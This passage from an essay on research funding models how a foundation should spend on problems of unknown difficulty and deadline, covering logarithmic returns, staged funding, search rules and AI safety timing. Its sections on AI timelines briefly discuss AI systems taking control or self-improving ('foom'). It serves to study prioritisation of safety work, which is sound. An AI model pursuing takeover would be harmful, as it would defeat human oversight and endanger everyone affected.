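Records of past drug projects can give the foundation a rough idea of what a new one will cost. They help much less with a problem unlike any solved before, such as building a profitable fusion power station. The foundation may not know whether success will take $10 million or $10 billion, or what the deadline is. Some researchers think that not knowing either is a reason to start early, and their main example is AI safety research.

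### What the next million buys

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple rule for such problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that spending on it achieves nothing until the total reaches *D*, when the problem is completely solved. The rule applies when a problem's difficulty is so uncertain that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, deserves a probability above about 30%.

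On a logarithmic scale, the probabilities for *D* then form a wide, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat block that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty *x* to the highest, *y*. The chance that a total spending of *z* is enough is the share of the block that lies below *z*:

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Every doubling of total spending therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success, a pattern called *logarithmic returns*. The derivative gives the value of one more dollar:

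$$\frac{dP}{dz} = \frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}.$$

Suppose the difficulty lies between $1 million and $10 billion, with a 25% chance of falling in each of the four tenfold ranges. Then ln(*y*/*x*) is 9.2. Once people have spent $10 million, the next $1 million adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of success, compared with about 0.01 percentage points once they have spent $1 billion.

These chances are estimated before anyone starts. If people have already spent *z* and would have noticed a solution, they can rule out every difficulty below *z*, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The value of the next dollar becomes 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). The next $1 million has a 1.4% chance of solving the problem after $10 million has been spent without success, and a 0.04% chance after $1 billion.

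A power law, which has no highest difficulty, gives a similar answer. After *z* of unsuccessful spending, the next dollar has a chance of *a*/*z* of solving the problem, where *a* is the tail exponent. Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. If the foundation thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, it should halve the chances it calculated before anyone started. Failure is then also evidence that the problem is impossible. After $1 billion without success, the chance that a solution exists would fall from 50% to 20%.

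Cotton-Barratt describes two kinds of problem that the rule doesn't fit. In one, the unknown step comes with a large routine task, such as a trial that will cost $1 billion whatever happens, so smaller sums can't succeed. In the other, people already know a slow but certain method, which limits the difficulty and makes success much more likely as spending approaches that limit. The rule also treats all spending as interchangeable. In Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, people divide their effort among approaches of unknown quality, and a failure can mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. The best search then alternates between new approaches and old ones that have already failed.

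Bergal's list of mathematical conjectures is a rough test of the power-law version. Under that version, if mathematicians put the same effort into a conjecture every year, its yearly chance of being solved should fall as it gets older. Bergal found a constant chance instead. That fits the power law only if the total work on a typical conjecture grows by a steady percentage each year. This is possible, but the data can't confirm it because they include dates but not effort.

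### How an unknown date changes the calculation

For a problem with a deadline, *z* has to be the total that everyone will spend before the deadline. If the deadline will certainly fall in year 50, $10 million adds the same amount to that total whether it is spent in year 1 or year 49, so diminishing returns give no reason to prefer either. Spending early has an advantage only because the deadline might come sooner.

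Suppose nobody has worked on the problem yet, and other funders will spend $10 million a year from now on. If the deadline falls in year 5, they will have spent $50 million, and $10 million from the foundation raises the chance of success by 2.0 percentage points. If it falls in year 50, they will have spent $500 million, and the same $10 million adds only 0.2 points.

Some projects help with only one of these deadlines. A quick fix based on existing methods may be useless in 50 years, while a new university department may produce nothing within five. If the foundation has to choose between two such projects that are otherwise equally good, it should choose the quick fix as long as the early deadline is more than about a ninth as likely as the late one.

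### Ord's reasons to wait and to hurry

The calculation so far assumes that $10 million buys equally useful work whenever the foundation spends it. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considered how the value of work changes with time. The essay is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but most of its reasoning applies to any distant problem.

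Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls *nearsightedness*. The further off a problem is, the less people know about which work on it will be useful. Someone who spends ten years on one danger may find that another was more important, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

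Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off. *Course setting*, or working out which direction to take, is more useful before people have gone far in the wrong one. *Self-improvement*, such as getting a degree or making an organisation more efficient, brings benefits for longer if it comes early. *Growth* means using work now to produce more work later. Invested money might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

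Ord's last reason to start early is serial depth. He compares research to a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish each storey before starting the next. He was least sure about this factor because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years. The histories of medicines and crops suggest much longer delays. If 15 years of the foundation's programme have to happen in sequence, no amount of money arriving ten years before the deadline will finish it in time.

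The foundation can use its $10 million to pay for research now, invest it at 5% a year and pay for research in year 25, or train people who will eventually do ten times as much research as the money would have bought directly.

| Use of the money | Added chance, deadline in year 5 | Added chance, deadline in year 50 | Research now is better if the early deadline is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
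| Research now | 2.0 points | 0.2 points | – |
| Invest for 25 years | 0 | 0.7 points | 20% |
| Train people | 0 | 2.0 points | 47% |

Nearsightedness makes little difference here. If only a tenth of the research done now would still be useful in year 50, the two thresholds rise to 26% and 50%. Research done now would help little with the late deadline anyway, so making it even less useful then changes the thresholds little. The return on training matters much more, and the tenfold figure is a guess.

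Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real or to earn academic respect for the subject. His advice relied partly on a survey of 174 AI experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, which seemed like plenty of time for growth.

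### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to weigh diminishing returns against Ord's considerations. He divided AI safety research into work for early arrival, meaning roughly human-level AI within 20 years (by 2035), and work for late arrival, meaning 20 to 70 years from 2015.

Write *S* for the soon problem and *L* for the later one. For either problem *X*,

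- *p*(*X*) is the probability that people will face it,
- *n*(*X*) is how relevant work done now will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness,
- *r*(*X*) is the total work that *X* will receive before people need the solution, weighted by relevance,
- *h*(*X*) is the work it has received so far.

The direct-work model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work on *X* is worth *p*(*X*)*n*(*X*)/*r*(*X*), so the ratio between the two problems is

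$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

The growth model assumes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the solution is needed. Suppose people have spent $10 million so far and the foundation adds $1 million. The total is then 10% higher than it would have been, and it stays 10% higher for as long as the growth lasts. With the difficulty range used above, that adds 1% to the chance of success whether the final total is $100 million or $1 billion. The deadline therefore drops out, and what matters is how little work a problem has received already:

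$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}.$$

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute to estimate the inputs:

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time of need, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

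With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra work for late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work for late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work for early arrival.

Different estimates can reverse both results. In the direct-work model, replacing the 10 with the lowest estimate, 1.4, lowers the ratio to 0.46. No other single estimate reverses that result, but two less extreme ones together, 0.5 for relevance and 5 for total work, lower the ratio to 0.55. The growth model's result is easier to reverse, because two of the five researchers gave estimates of past work high enough to make early arrival the better target. Across all combinations of the estimates, the ratio ranges from 0.12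 to 153 in the direct-work model and from 0.17 to 17 in the growth model.

Cotton-Barratt warns against averaging the ratio between the values of two kinds of work over a range like that. If one kind is equally likely to be ten times better or ten times worse than the other, it is about five times better on average, but by the same calculation so is the other. It makes more sense to estimate the expected value of each kind separately and compare the two.

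Cotton-Barratt thinks the true answer lies somewhere between the models, so the two kinds of work are probably about equally valuable, and an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also suspects that people neglect early arrival for social reasons. A person who spends 20 years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will most likely look foolish at the end, even if the decision was right.

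Very few people were asked, and they all worked at the same institute. The formulas are more useful than the 3.3 and the 0.66 because they show what people would have to disagree about. But the formulas depend on returns being logarithmic, and Cotton-Barratt notes that returns diminishing at a different rate could change the answer substantially.

### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that most AI safety research should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives two general reasons: people will know more later, and money saved now will buy more work then. He accepts that AI will eventually deserve a lot of attention, but thinks useful work on a technology's problems usually begins once there are concrete designs.

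Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. Setting up a research field on nuclear war would have been absurd then. He thinks people should build a field only when the time left before they need it is roughly how long it takes to build. He also worries that if experts raise the alarm too early, the public will have learned to ignore them by the time the danger is real.

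Whether to start early depends heavily on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in big jumps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the hazard rate is constant and the chance next year is 0.5%, which Hanson agrees would be high enough to justify acting now. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 10% more or less than 200 years, so the chance is practically zero next year and stays near zero until close to the end of that period. Hanson thinks the history of innovation supports the second case, since even the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps.

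Hanson makes an exception for one scenario, which he and others call "foom". In this scenario, a single AI system run by a small team improves itself so quickly that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could correct mistakes after that, so the work would have to be done beforehand. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson calls foom the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so early, but considers it unlikely. In a later post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he says he is puzzled that many experts reject the scenario but still treat the work as urgent.

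Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, answered the 2017 post with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He argues that gradual progress can also leave too little time. Designing an AI system to share human values adds a constraint that may make the system more expensive. If the first human-level systems don't have those values, safer ones may never catch up. By the time everyone can see the difficulty, much more capable systems may soon follow.

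In the comments on the post, Hanson says that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". If so, a large late effort can replace a small early one, and it hardly matters how much of the work has to be done in sequence. One commenter disagrees, comparing the problem to inventing general relativity, which fifty Einsteins would not have done fifty times as fast. Another points out that more teams do help when each can try separately for the same breakthrough. Dai thinks some of the work involves philosophical questions that might take a century to answer, so a ten-year warning would be far too short. Hanson doubts that philosophy will be much use and expects most progress to come from experiments on real systems.

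They also disagree about whether saving money would help. Dai argues that the field already has trouble finding qualified researchers, and that it still will when the danger is obvious and funding is plentiful. A funder who saves money until then would be adding to funds that nobody can spend well. Researchers can't save their time, since doing nothing today doesn't create more researchers later. This seems right about a field short of people, but it supports training researchers as much as doing research.

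One commenter reaches Cotton-Barratt's conclusion with a shorter argument. If a sudden leap and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress would attract ten times as much funding before the end, today's money should go towards the sudden-leap scenario. Hanson replies that the speed of change matters less than whether people get a warning and can move resources in time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people would act on a warning about AI. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky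 argues that AI has no equivalent, and that people who plan to wait for a sign rarely say what the sign is or how many years could be left for work after it.

His argument is stronger against the world as a whole than against a single funder, because a foundation can write down today which events would make it start and check that each would leave enough time for the research. If it can't think of any such event, it is delaying without knowing what warning it is waiting for.

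Hanson's position is also less absolute than his analogy between AI now and nuclear weapons in the year 1000 suggests. He thinks a few people should follow the problem now so they can alert everyone else, but he objects to spending much more than that. The analogy depends on his 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. People in the year 1000 had no reason to expect nuclear weapons within their lifetimes. But for someone who sees a 20% chance of a deadline within five years, it is already time to build the field under Hanson's own rule.

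### What has happened to the forecasts

Forecasts of AI have changed a lot since Ord and Cotton-Barratt wrote. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) reports that the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 years away within five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that in February 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in mid-2030. By July 2026, the Metaculus forecast had moved later, to October 2032.

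Experts still disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI to advance quickly, has a median estimate of 2030 for systems that match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Ord's own median estimate is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Because these milestones differ, only part of the gap between the dates reflects disagreement.

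Ord mainly argues that a median leaves out most of what these people believe. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks people should plan for the whole range rather than one end of it, and that if they wait for the uncertainty to resolve, only the crudest responses will be left.

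Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, and then to have some influence. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. That is close to the 78% chance the foundation's 5-year programme had of finishing in time with a constant 5% hazard. If the book would have been three times as good as the best quick project with no deadline, it is still 2.4 times as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time.

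The loss grows with the lead time. By Ord's median, a project that takes 12 years keeps only half its value, and the foundation's 25-year programme would keep less. He also notes that quick projects may deserve a bonus because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. In the foundation's example, the bonus was about ninefold, which far outweighs a 20% loss. The five-year book is a good argument against the view that long projects are pointless, but it doesn't show that long projects are better than short ones.

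The new forecasts change the inputs to Cotton-Barratt's models. Ord now gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2038, so arrival before 2035 is nearly as likely as arrival in the following 50 years. In 2015, the median estimate of the ratio between those two chances was 0.22 to 1. If nothing else had changed, both models would now favour work for early arrival. But Ord believes people working on AI safety already concentrate heavily on short timelines, perhaps too heavily. If the two periods are equally likely and early arrival has received three times as much work, the growth model gives a ratio of 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, which favours work for late arrival by three to one.

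### What success is worth in each case

Cotton-Barratt's models treat a solution as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It defines *leverage* as the good that work can do if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. It compares three arrival dates for AI systems that can do all AI research themselves: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

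People often say that leverage is highest if AI comes soon, because few people are ready and the risk of AI systems taking control is greater. Forethought adds that the value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future is afterward, and other things can spoil that future. If AI arrives in 2027, a small group might use it to seize power before governments can react. If it arrives in 2045, authoritarian governments may have more influence over it, and there will have been more time for a war or an engineered pandemic.

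Two members of the team estimated these risks separately and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. Both found the future most valuable if AI arrives in 2035. One estimated that its value would be 29% higher than if AI arrives in 2027, and the other estimated 54% higher. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of a takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to be as good as work aimed at 2035 that reduces it by 1 point.

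Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years, while a later date leaves time to train people and start organisations. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on dates more than ten years away, since such work matters only if no takeover happens, and a takeover seems less likely if people have longer to prepare.

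The numbers are weak evidence. The two estimates of the future's value for 2035 differ by a factor of four, although the ratios between dates differ less. Forethought admits that the same people might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Even taken at face value, a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 would only reduce Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6. The distinction between researchers and funders seems more dependable, because it depends on how quickly each can do something useful.

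### Leaving the work to later AI

Hanson claims that later researchers will have better tools. In the extreme case, those tools would do the research themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. If that is likely to happen soon, much of the work people could do now might be wasted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to later AI, but think they have to work on others sooner. A new weapon might appear before any AI system that is both highly capable and trustworthy. Some agreements are easier to reach early. Countries may accept a deal to share power while none knows who will come out ahead, and refuse it once one is winning. Early decisions can also set precedents, for instance on who owns resources in space.

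Other work involves delays that greater intelligence can't remove. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, with slower gains in fields that need long or expensive experiments, including drug development.

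This suggests how the foundation could divide up its 25-year programme, which has 15 years of sequential work and 10 years of work that more teams could share. Suppose that in ten years AI systems can do the shareable work almost instantly but can't speed up the rest. If the foundation waits for them before starting anything, it will finish in year 25, no sooner than if it had started today without their help. If it starts the sequential work now and leaves the rest for the AI systems, it will finish in year 15, provided the work can be done in that order. If those systems never arrive, it can do the remaining ten years of work itself and still finish in year 25.

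## Paying for research in stages

So far, the foundation has had to pay the whole $10 million at the start or buy a separate study first. But most research budgets are spent over several years, so a funder can pay for the early part, look at the results and then decide whether to pay for the rest.

Suppose the 25-year programme costs $0.4 million a year, and the foundation commits only to the first five years, for $2 million. Suppose also that this work reveals as much about the final benefit as the pilot project described earlier, whose error had a spread of 1. With the narrow prior, the full programme loses $0.9 million on average. After five years, the foundation will have a new estimate. It should continue if the new expected benefit is more than the $8 million it still has to pay. The first $2 million no longer matters, because stopping won't recover it. The new estimate passes this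 test in about 45% of cases, and averages $14.4 million when it does. In millions of dollars, starting is therefore worth

$$0.446 \times (14.37 - 8) - 2 \approx 0.8.$$

The first stage is worth funding even though the full programme isn't. A separate pilot that cost the same and provided as much information would gain less than $0.1 million, because the foundation would still have to pay the full $10 million afterwards.

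| Option | Net benefit, prior spread 1 | Net benefit, prior spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |
| Commit $10 million at the start | −$0.9m | $25.6m |
| Pay in two stages | $0.8m | $27.4m |

Paying in stages is the best option at every prior spread from 1 to 2. The staff would therefore choose it under maximality, E-admissibility, maximin or minimax regret, and they can start without agreeing on a prior.

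The result depends on learning enough while most of the money is still unspent. With the narrow prior, the first stage loses money if its error has a spread of more than about 2.1 (a 90% interval whose top is roughly a thousand times its bottom). It also loses money, $0.7 million on average, if it provides as much information as before but costs $6 million of the $10 million. A programme that spends its first years building a laboratory could easily have both problems.

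### When to keep going

Majd and Pindyck's firm could also stop partway, but its news came from the market. In research, the news usually comes from the work itself. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, found a rule for this case. (Weitzman is the economist behind the dismal theorem.)

Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ the expected benefit if the project is finished, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit. The funder should continue if

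$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,] = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(\mu/\sigma)},$$

where *Y* follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the share of it to the left of a point. For a project with $10 million left to spend, the rule gives these cut-offs:

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
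|---|---|
| 0 | $10m |
| $5m | $7.9m |
| $10m | $3.0m |
| $12.5m | about 0 |
| $20m | −$10.4m |

The cut-off is negative because the expected benefit in the formula includes bad results that nobody would use. For example, a new technology might turn out worse than the existing one, and the funder would then stop before finishing it. As with Bar-Ilan and Strange's factory, more uncertainty can favour starting because the funder can give up.

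The exact rule needs several conditions:

- The benefit follows a bell curve, and the funder receives it only after every stage is complete.
- The stages have a fixed order, and the funder can stop at any moment.
- The remaining uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so halving the cost left to pay also halves σ.
- Time has no cost of its own.

The third condition matters most for a research funder. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models remove a lot of uncertainty at little cost. When early tests do this, a funder should be willing to start a project with a much lower expected benefit. If the uncertainty mostly disappears near the end, the expected benefit needed to start a large project approaches its full cost, and paying in stages adds little. Funders can sometimes avoid this by first doing the tests that provide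 the most information per dollar.

σ also covers only the uncertainty that the research will resolve. Roberts and Weitzman show that any doubt left at the end has no effect on the decision. The foundation's 100,000-fold interval therefore isn't a reason to start unless the programme's own results will narrow it. Nor does the bell curve fit research that depends on a sudden breakthrough, since the estimate may then hardly move for years before jumping.

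### Choosing which approach to try first

Often a funder has several ways to approach the same problem and needs only one to work. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes this as Pandora choosing among closed boxes. Each box costs money to open, reveals its reward after a delay, and has its own probabilities for the reward. Pandora can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward.

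The solution gives each box a *reservation price*, *z*. This is the amount Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between keeping it and opening that one box:

$$z = -c + \beta\,E[\max(x,z)], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Here *r* is the interest rate, and β is the value today of a dollar received when Pandora learns what is in the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first and stop once she finds a reward above the reservation prices of all the remaining boxes.

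Weitzman's example is a research department choosing between two technologies that would make the same product more cheaply, with interest at 10% per period:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 (20% chance) or 0 |
| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Value if it were the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
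| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and it saves more on average, but the department should try omega first. If omega succeeds, the department saves 240 and doesn't need alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with alpha is less useful because the department would still want to try omega after a result of 55. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem (2023)*, a survey of later work, makes the same point with a pair of boxes where opening the safer one first never removes the need to open the other.

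However, starting with omega is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha, 56.3 compared with 55.9. Omega should also come first only if its result arrives within about 2.1 periods. If it took three periods, omega's reservation price would fall from 58.0 to 40.3. The department would then develop alpha first and never try omega, because even alpha's worse result, 55, is more than 40.3.

Weitzman suggests that a higher discount rate can roughly represent a deadline. Suppose the foundation has two approaches to the same problem, each costing $10 million and having a 20% chance of producing $1 billion. With 5% interest and a constant 5% chance of the deadline arriving each year, the reservation price is $216 million for an approach that takes 5 years and $7 million for one that takes 25 years. The slow approach would be worth trying first only if success would produce about $13 billion.

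The rule assumes that the boxes' contents are unrelated, but one failed experiment is often evidence about how the next will turn out. It also doesn't allow for stopping a project halfway or running several at once. If a firm deadline leaves time for only one attempt, the department should choose alpha, which is worth more on its own.

### Running several approaches at once

A funder who can't try approaches one after another may be able to try them at the same time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. The US Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

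| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes costs less on average than building one. The second adds $10 million, but it lowers the chance of ending up with a bad design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. Nelson compared only strategies that built the prototypes simultaneously, and Scherer added the last row. Before counting delay, building up to three in sequence costs less than building two at once, and it is the better of the two if each month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

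In an earlier RAND study, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Nobody knew which approach was best in the wartime atomic bomb project. According to Scherer, it began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and the ranking of their prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

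If each approach succeeds independently with probability *p*, costs *c*, and one success is worth *B*, then running *n* at once is worth

$$B\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] - nc.$$

Suppose success is worth $100 million, and each approach costs $10 million and has a 20% chance. The first approach adds $20 million of expected benefit, the second $16 million, the third $12.8 million, the fourth $10.2 million and the fifth $8.2 million, which is less than it costs. The foundation should therefore fund four at once, for an expected gain of $19 million. Trying the same four one at a time would save about $10 million on average, because an early success makes the rest unnecessary. But if each takes five years and the deadline is certain to fall in year 7, only the first can finish in time, and the expected gain from trying them one at a time drops to $10 million.

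Independence is a strong assumption, because every approach will fail if the result is impossible. Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, follow the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan in splitting a project's chance of success into the chance that the result is possible and the chance that the proposed method achieves it if so. Suppose the 20% in the example comes from a 50% chance that the result is possible and, if it is, a 40% chance that each method works. The second approach then adds $12 million in expected value and the third adds $7.2 million, so the foundation should fund two approaches instead of four.

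Choosing how many approaches to try is harder when the rewards are very uneven. Scherer simulated projects as darts thrown at a board with 100 lognormal payoffs. The thrower kept every payoff hit, but hitting the same one twice earned nothing extra. When each throw cost $8,000, 20 throws made the most profit of the numbers he tried. His distribution has an average of about $14,200, but the payoffs in his 40 experiments averaged only $7,032. The best number is 57 throws if payoffs average $14,200, but at $7,032 every throw loses money on average, so the profit he found at 20 throws came from lucky hits. Scherer warns that the results vary greatly. A funder with a few dozen past projects would have at least as much trouble estimating the average.

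Funders can also combine the two strategies. In another of Scherer's calculations, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, a success brings $25,000 a year until year 25, and interest is 6%. The best plan with a single round has 108 experiments. Splitting the work into two rounds, and running the second only if the first fails, raises the profit substantially but increases the average time from 1 year to 1.42 years. A third or fourth round adds little profit.

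### When results arrive late

Splitting work into rounds assumes the first results arrive before the second round begins. In the model by Klein and colleagues, every attempt takes a fixed time to produce a result, and nobody knows at first whether the innovation is possible. If it is, spending more makes success more likely. Each failure, once observed, makes everyone less confident that the innovation is possible.

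If results came immediately, a single funder should spend as fast as possible until that belief falls to a cut-off, then stop for good. With a lag, money spent today may be wasted because an earlier attempt has already succeeded and nobody knows it yet. Klein and colleagues prove that it is then best to spend in waves. The funder starts at full speed, slows down while many results are outstanding, and speeds up again when fewer are. A longer lag also raises the cut-off, because the reward comes later. At 5% interest, the cut-off is 2.7 times as high for a 25-year lag as for a 5-year lag.

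Competing investors spend the same total as a single funder, but at the wrong times. Each has only one chance to invest and worries that someone before them has already succeeded. In one example, results take a year and investors initially think there is a 40% chance that the innovation is possible. They invest as much as they can for almost six months, then nothing until the first results arrive. If they start 90% confident, they never stop completely. The paper cites American data from 1968 to 2020 in which firms' research spending pauses and then jumps. This fits the model, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

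The model has no final deadline. If there is one within 30 years and results take 25, the foundation can't learn from one attempt before starting another, because every attempt has to begin in the first five years.

Pauses within a programme can also use up the time left. Suppose the foundation stops work for a year to review the first stage. With the 30-year deadline, a one-year delay loses 20% of the benefit of a 25-year programme. Under the narrow prior, the first stage then loses $0.3 million instead of gaining $0.8 million. Under the wide prior, paying in stages is worth $20.6 million, less than the $25.6 million from committing everything at the start. With a constant 5% hazard, the pause does less harm, and the first stage still gains $0.5 million under the narrow prior.

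The foundation can avoid this loss by continuing the work during the review. Another year costs $0.4 million, and under the narrow prior there is a 55% chance that the reviewers will recommend stopping, so continuing wastes about $0.2 million on average. A pause makes more sense when the next stage is expensive, such as a large clinical trial.

### Whether funders stop, and how well they can forecast

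All of these gains depend on the foundation stopping programmes that fail its review. Under the narrow prior, it has to stop at least 51% of those programmes for the first stage to be worth funding.

Scherer's histories show that organisations can drop weak approaches. In 1934, the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and experimented further with only five. In November 1942, the atomic bomb project cancelled its plant for separating uranium by centrifuge because the method had proved intractable. These are famous projects that succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary funder stops a failing grant. Stopping can also mean giving up something useful. The centrifuge later became the preferred method in poorer countries, though cancelling it may still have been right for a project that needed a bomb within a few years.

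Stopping at the right time also requires reasonable forecasts. Wu and Dworkin, of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed that reviewers make checkable predictions about a proposal's results. Reviewers would give the probability of reaching each milestone with and without the grant, and score its scientific and social impact. After the project, experts would score what it achieved. Funders rarely used forecasts at the time. Wu and Dworkin knew of only one, Open Philanthropy, that had publicised its internal forecasts about grants, and those forecasts didn't directly influence its funding decisions.

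According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress Forecasting* (2024), a small group of experts tried the method in autumn 2023 on five life science proposals, each with two milestones. Five proposals are too few to show whether reviewers can tell strong projects from weak ones, even if the forecasts prove accurate.

The scoring also needs care when impacts vary widely. Wu and Dworkin use a scale from 1 to 10 on which each extra point means twice the impact, so a 10 is worth 512 times as much as a 1. But their formula multiplies the probability by the score, so a 10% chance of a 10 counts the same as a certain 1, although its expected impact is about 51 times as large. A funder ranking projects by expected impact should convert the scores back into impact before averaging. Even then, a 512-fold scale is too narrow for the foundation's 100,000-fold interval.

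A funder that backs only the proposals with the highest forecasts will also never find out how the others would have done. The optimizer's curse will make its reviewers look too optimistic, and the funder won't know whether their low forecasts were more accurate. Paying for the first stage of a few low-rated proposals would help test those forecasts and, in the foundation's case, would cost a fifth as much as funding them in full.
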